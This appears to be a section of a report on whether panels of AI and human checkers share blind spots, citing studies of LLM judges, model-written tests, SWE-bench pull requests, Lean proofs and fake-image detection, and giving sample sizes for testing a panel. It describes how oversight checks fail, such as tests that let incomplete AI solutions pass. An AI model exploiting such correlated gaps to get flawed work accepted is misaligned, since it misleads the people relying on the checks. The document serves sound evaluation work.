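A checker that works differently from a language model may make different mistakes, but this has to be measured too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with two purpose-built decision models from different vendors. Both kinds of judge often made the same errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they used more reasoning. The shared errors might come from shared training data, unstated grading conventions or overly literal reading, but the study could not separate these causes.

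Running code against tests shows what the code does, whereas a reviewer has to predict it and might misread the code. But someone still has to decide what the correct output is. If the same model writes both the program and its tests, it can put the same misunderstanding into both.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often a model's tests miss faults when it has already written the code. The researchers collected faulty programs written by five models, leaving out faults that were easy to expose. Each model wrote tests either after producing the faulty code in the same conversation or in a new conversation with only the task description. Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone.

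Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the disadvantage. Most test suites ran more than 95% of the program's lines, so skipped code does not explain the missed faults. Models that had seen the code often wrote tests that triggered the fault but did not detect it, probably because the tests' expected outputs were wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check this directly.

Even when they didn't see the code, the models missed three quarters of these deliberately difficult faults. The experiment didn't compare tests written by the same model with tests written by a different one, so it doesn't show how much a model from a second developer would help.

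Tests written by people also miss problems. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for how inconsistent maintainers are. Some rejections concerned only style, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which their projects had already adopted, so a rejection doesn't always mean a change was faulty.

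A proof checker such as Lean verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones. It applies fixed rules instead of predicting text, so a language model's errors can't make it accept an invalid step. However, it doesn't check whether the original claim was translated correctly into formal language. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. A model that overlooks this rule may state and prove a different theorem from the one intended, and a second model may overlook it too. Anyone who relies on a second model to compare the formal statement with the original is assuming that its errors are independent of the first model's, and would need to test that assumption separately.

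**Human reviewers.** *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) compared people with four language models that can read images. The task was to tell 200 real photographs, of the kind used as evidence in consumer disputes, from 1,200 AI-generated versions. Whether a person was right correlated at 0.26–0.34 with whether a given model was right, compared with 0.66–0.84 between models.

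All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fake images, compared with 9.9% if their errors had been independent. About two thirds of this gap arises because some of the six image generators produced fakes that were harder for every model to detect. The models caught nearly all the fakes from one generator and only 5.9% of those from another. If we assume independence separately for each generator, the reported detection rates imply that all four models would miss about 29% of the fakes overall.

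People can have a low correlation with the models and still be poor checkers, since a coin toss would have a correlation of zero. On the images that were hardest for the models, people caught 48.5% of the fakes but also called 36% of the real photographs fake. They were untrained, and most fake images had only one or two human judgements, so random guessing probably lowered the measured correlation. Trained examiners might be more accurate and also more correlated with the models.

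People may be especially useful for noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of clinical notes were worse at detecting omissions than other errors. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking more votes, did not make the judges reliable enough to use on single notes. The paper cites a separate study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. The doctors had a different task, so this only weakly suggests that human errors follow a different pattern, and they still missed most of the problems.

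The way a company combines human and AI reviewers can also make them less independent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that would let incomplete solutions pass, while a review led by AI agents found this problem in 4.1%. The engineers evidently noticed problems that the agents missed. But both groups examined only the 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter, so neither could catch a faulty task that the filter had missed.

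Giving two checkers different documents can keep one faulty document from misleading both. But two searches may return pages that copied the same error from one source, so a company should trace the evidence to its origin before treating it as separate. Zinner found that varying the evidence helped less than replacing one of the AI systems. However, the replacement changed several things, including the service that ran the model, so this doesn't show that the change of developer was the reason.

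Developers could also train models to disagree. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) adapts negative correlation learning, a method from 1999, to train language models one after another and reward each new model for differing from the earlier ones. A model can earn this reward without becoming a better check. For example, two models may both give the right next word a probability of 90% and differ only in how they divide the remaining 10% among implausible words. The researchers therefore also tried a version that considers only the most probable word. Even that version could reward a model for replacing right answers with wrong ones, so the resulting models would still have to be tested for shared mistakes.

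### How to test a proposed panel

The most direct way to test a panel is to give every member the same labelled cases. The cases should resemble the work the panel will check and include both sound and defective items. Someone has to determine the correct verdicts independently of the models being tested, for example by running the code or asking experts. If there are too few natural errors, the company can plant some, as Litvak did in psychology papers. The planted errors should include omissions, because testing only with inserted mistakes could make the panel look better than it is.

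Each checker should judge every case separately, with the same instructions and tools it will have in use. The company can then count how many defects each checker misses, how many they all miss, and how many sound items the panel rejects under its intended voting rule. It should compare the panel with its best member and with repeated answers from that member, since either may do as well for less money.

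If the company picks the best of many possible panels using one set of cases, that panel's score on those cases will exaggerate its performance, because some of its apparent advantage will be luck. The company should therefore set aside some of the labelled cases and use them only to test the chosen panel.

Showing that joint failures are rare takes many defective cases. If the true rate of joint misses is $b$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ defective cases is $(1-b)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $b$ after seeing none, we need this chance to be at most 5%, which requires about $3/b$ cases. The table shows how many defective cases are needed if the panel jointly misses none, one or two.

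| Rate to rule out | No joint misses | One joint miss | Two joint misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |

Only defective cases count towards these totals. If 5% of a company's work is defective, the company would need to label about 6,000 ordinary items to find 299 defects. This is a good reason to plant errors or look for cases likely to contain them.

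Estimating a rate takes more cases than ruling one out. Estimating it to within roughly half its value takes about 15 joint misses, and estimating it to within a fifth takes about 100. At a true rate of 1%, collecting that many misses would take about 1,500 and 10,000 defective cases. In Litvak's test, seven of 100 errors were missed by every system, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 14%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the errors came from only ten papers and errors in the same paper may be similarly hard to find.

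Detecting a strong dependence between two checkers takes fewer cases. When each checker misses 10% of defects, 300 defective cases should include about 3 that both miss if their errors are independent, and about 11 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

Once the panel is in use, the company can have people check a random sample of accepted work. If they find no defects in 299 items, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted items are defective, provided the reviewers would have noticed any defects. Rechecking the items on which the models were least certain may find more errors, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how many remain. The sampling should continue after the initial test, because developers update their models and Kuai and colleagues warn that dependence measured in one version may not last.
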